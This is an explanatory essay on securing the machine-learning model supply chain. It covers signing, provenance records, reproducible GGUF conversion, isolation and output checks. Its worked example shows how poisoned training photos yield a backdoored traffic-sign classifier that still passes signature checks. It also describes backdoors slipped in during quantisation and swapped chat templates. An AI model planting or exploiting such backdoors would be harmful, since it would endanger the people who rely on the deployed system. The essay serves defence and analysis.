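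The log makes a false signature visible but does not prevent it. A publisher who watches the log can notice a signature they never made, and users can check that they received the same version as everyone else. This would help against stolen accounts. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A thief with one of these tokens could upload a changed model, but could not sign it without also controlling the account that the publisher uses for signing.

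Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that signing requires few resources and that hubs can add it without changing the machine-learning libraries. They are responding to possible objections that such measures are too burdensome, or premature while the tools are still changing. Their argument seems right for publishers, but getting users to check signatures is harder.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) found that companies still have to manually set up their servers to check signatures when downloading models. Red Hat sells a product that includes a tool for this. The October 2025 release of Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025), the program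 that creates and checks the signatures, was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose the camera firm downloads a traffic-sign classifier from a company it knows. The company bought 50,000 photographs from a contractor, and a few dozen of them showed stop signs with a yellow sticker but were labeled "speed limit".

1. The company trains its network on the photographs and gets weights Θ with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is normal, so nobody notices.
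2. It saves Θ as safetensors, computes the hashes of all the files, and signs the list.
3. The firm downloads the files, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Everything matches.
4. The firm builds the network into its cameras, and somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign.

The signature check correctly confirmed that the files are the ones the company published, but they already contained the backdoor when the company signed them. If the company had been malicious and added the backdoor through its loss function, steps 2 and 3 would have had the same results. An insider could also add a backdoor. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run.

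The signature is still useful after the attack because the company cannot plausibly deny that it published the model. This strengthens the argument that a known supplier has a reputation to lose. The risk to its reputation deters a malicious company, but not the contractor's employee, who is not named anywhere.

### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record is a signed statement of what went into a model, such as its data, training program and parent model. If the company had published one and the contractor's photographs later turned out to be poisoned, the camera firm could have found out that its classifier was affected. Most models on hubs have only a model card, a description that the uploader writes and nobody verifies.

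Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to check claims about training data without publishing the data. The trainer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every training example, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a picture was in the set, the trainer reveals only the hashes along the path from that picture to the top, about 20 for a million pictures. If the tree is suitably ordered, the trainer can also prove that a picture was not in the set. A victim could ask for this proof of absence for each known poisoned picture.

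Publishing a dataset's top hash doesn't prove that the trainer used that dataset. A malicious trainer could publish the top hash of a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one. Ruling this out requires a proof of the training itself, and Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system for producing such proofs that works for large models.

The original developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights, not compressed copies. Someone dishonest can add a backdoor while making a compressed copy and put a valid signature on the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether users could catch this by repeating the conversion and comparing the files. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined on Hugging Face recorded enough about the conversion to repeat it. An honest copy may also fail to match because different computers can round slightly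 differently during conversion.

The missing information is fairly minor. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly the converter had compressed each part. They reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One compiler setting made the results identical on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. If converters adopted that setting and recorded their inputs, checking a copy would become routine. An exact match would still not rule out a dormant backdoor that compression activates.

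### Protections and the choices that follow

The table assumes that the user actually carries out each check.

| Protection | Backdoored weights | Load-time code | Altered companion file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File scanning | No protection | Catches known patterns in supported formats | Often misses altered chat templates |
| Run-time detection | No protection | Catches code that does harm during the test | Catches it only if it does harm during the test |
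| Safetensors | No protection | Keeps code out of the weights file only | No protection |
| Updated loading library | No protection | Closes known flaws | Closes known flaws in how the library reads these files |
| Signature over all files | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing |
| Provenance record | Can link the model to bad data or a bad parent | Can link the model to a bad parent | Can link the model to a bad parent |
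| Repeating the conversion from a trusted original | Reveals changes by the converter | Reveals changes by the converter | Reveals changes by the converter |
| Loading in isolation | No protection | Limits the damage | Limits the damage while the model stays isolated |
| Limiting what the model can do | Limits the damage | No protection | Limits the damage |

The table shows the least protection against backdoored weights, and developers' discussions show a similar gap. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 753 security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub. Unsafe loading was among the most frequent problems. Developers seldom had a concrete fix for problems with the models and data themselves.

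A victim first has to decide whose model to use. The original developer's upload is usually safer than a stranger's copy, especially if the developer signs it and would be hurt by a scandal. A company that needs a smaller version can compress the original itself, so it doesn't have to trust a third party to convert it.

The next step is to pin an exact version. Hubs give every version of a repository its own identifier, and software can request that version instead of the latest one. In the November attack on GGUF users, the attacker replaced harmless templates days after the upload, so anyone who had pinned the first version would have kept the harmless template. Pinning preserves whatever was in the chosen version, so somebody should examine that version first. The loading library should instead be kept up to date, because old versions keep their known flaws.

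Loading the model in isolation means using a separate machine or container with no passwords, no access keys and no open internet connection. Such defences, which a security chief quoted by Mascellino calls "unglamorous", work even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. If the model comes as a pickle, the user can load it there, save the weights as safetensors and move only that file to other machines. Malicious code might change the weights during the conversion, but this adds little risk because the attacker had already chosen them.

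Finally, the victim can limit what the finished system does based only on the model's output. If an agent needs a person's approval to run a command, a backdoor can't make it run one unnoticed, but the agent also works more slowly. The camera firm could compare its classifier's answers with a map of known stop signs and have the car slow down when they disagree. This would catch many stickered signs without anyone having to find the backdoor, but it would miss any that were put up after the map was made.
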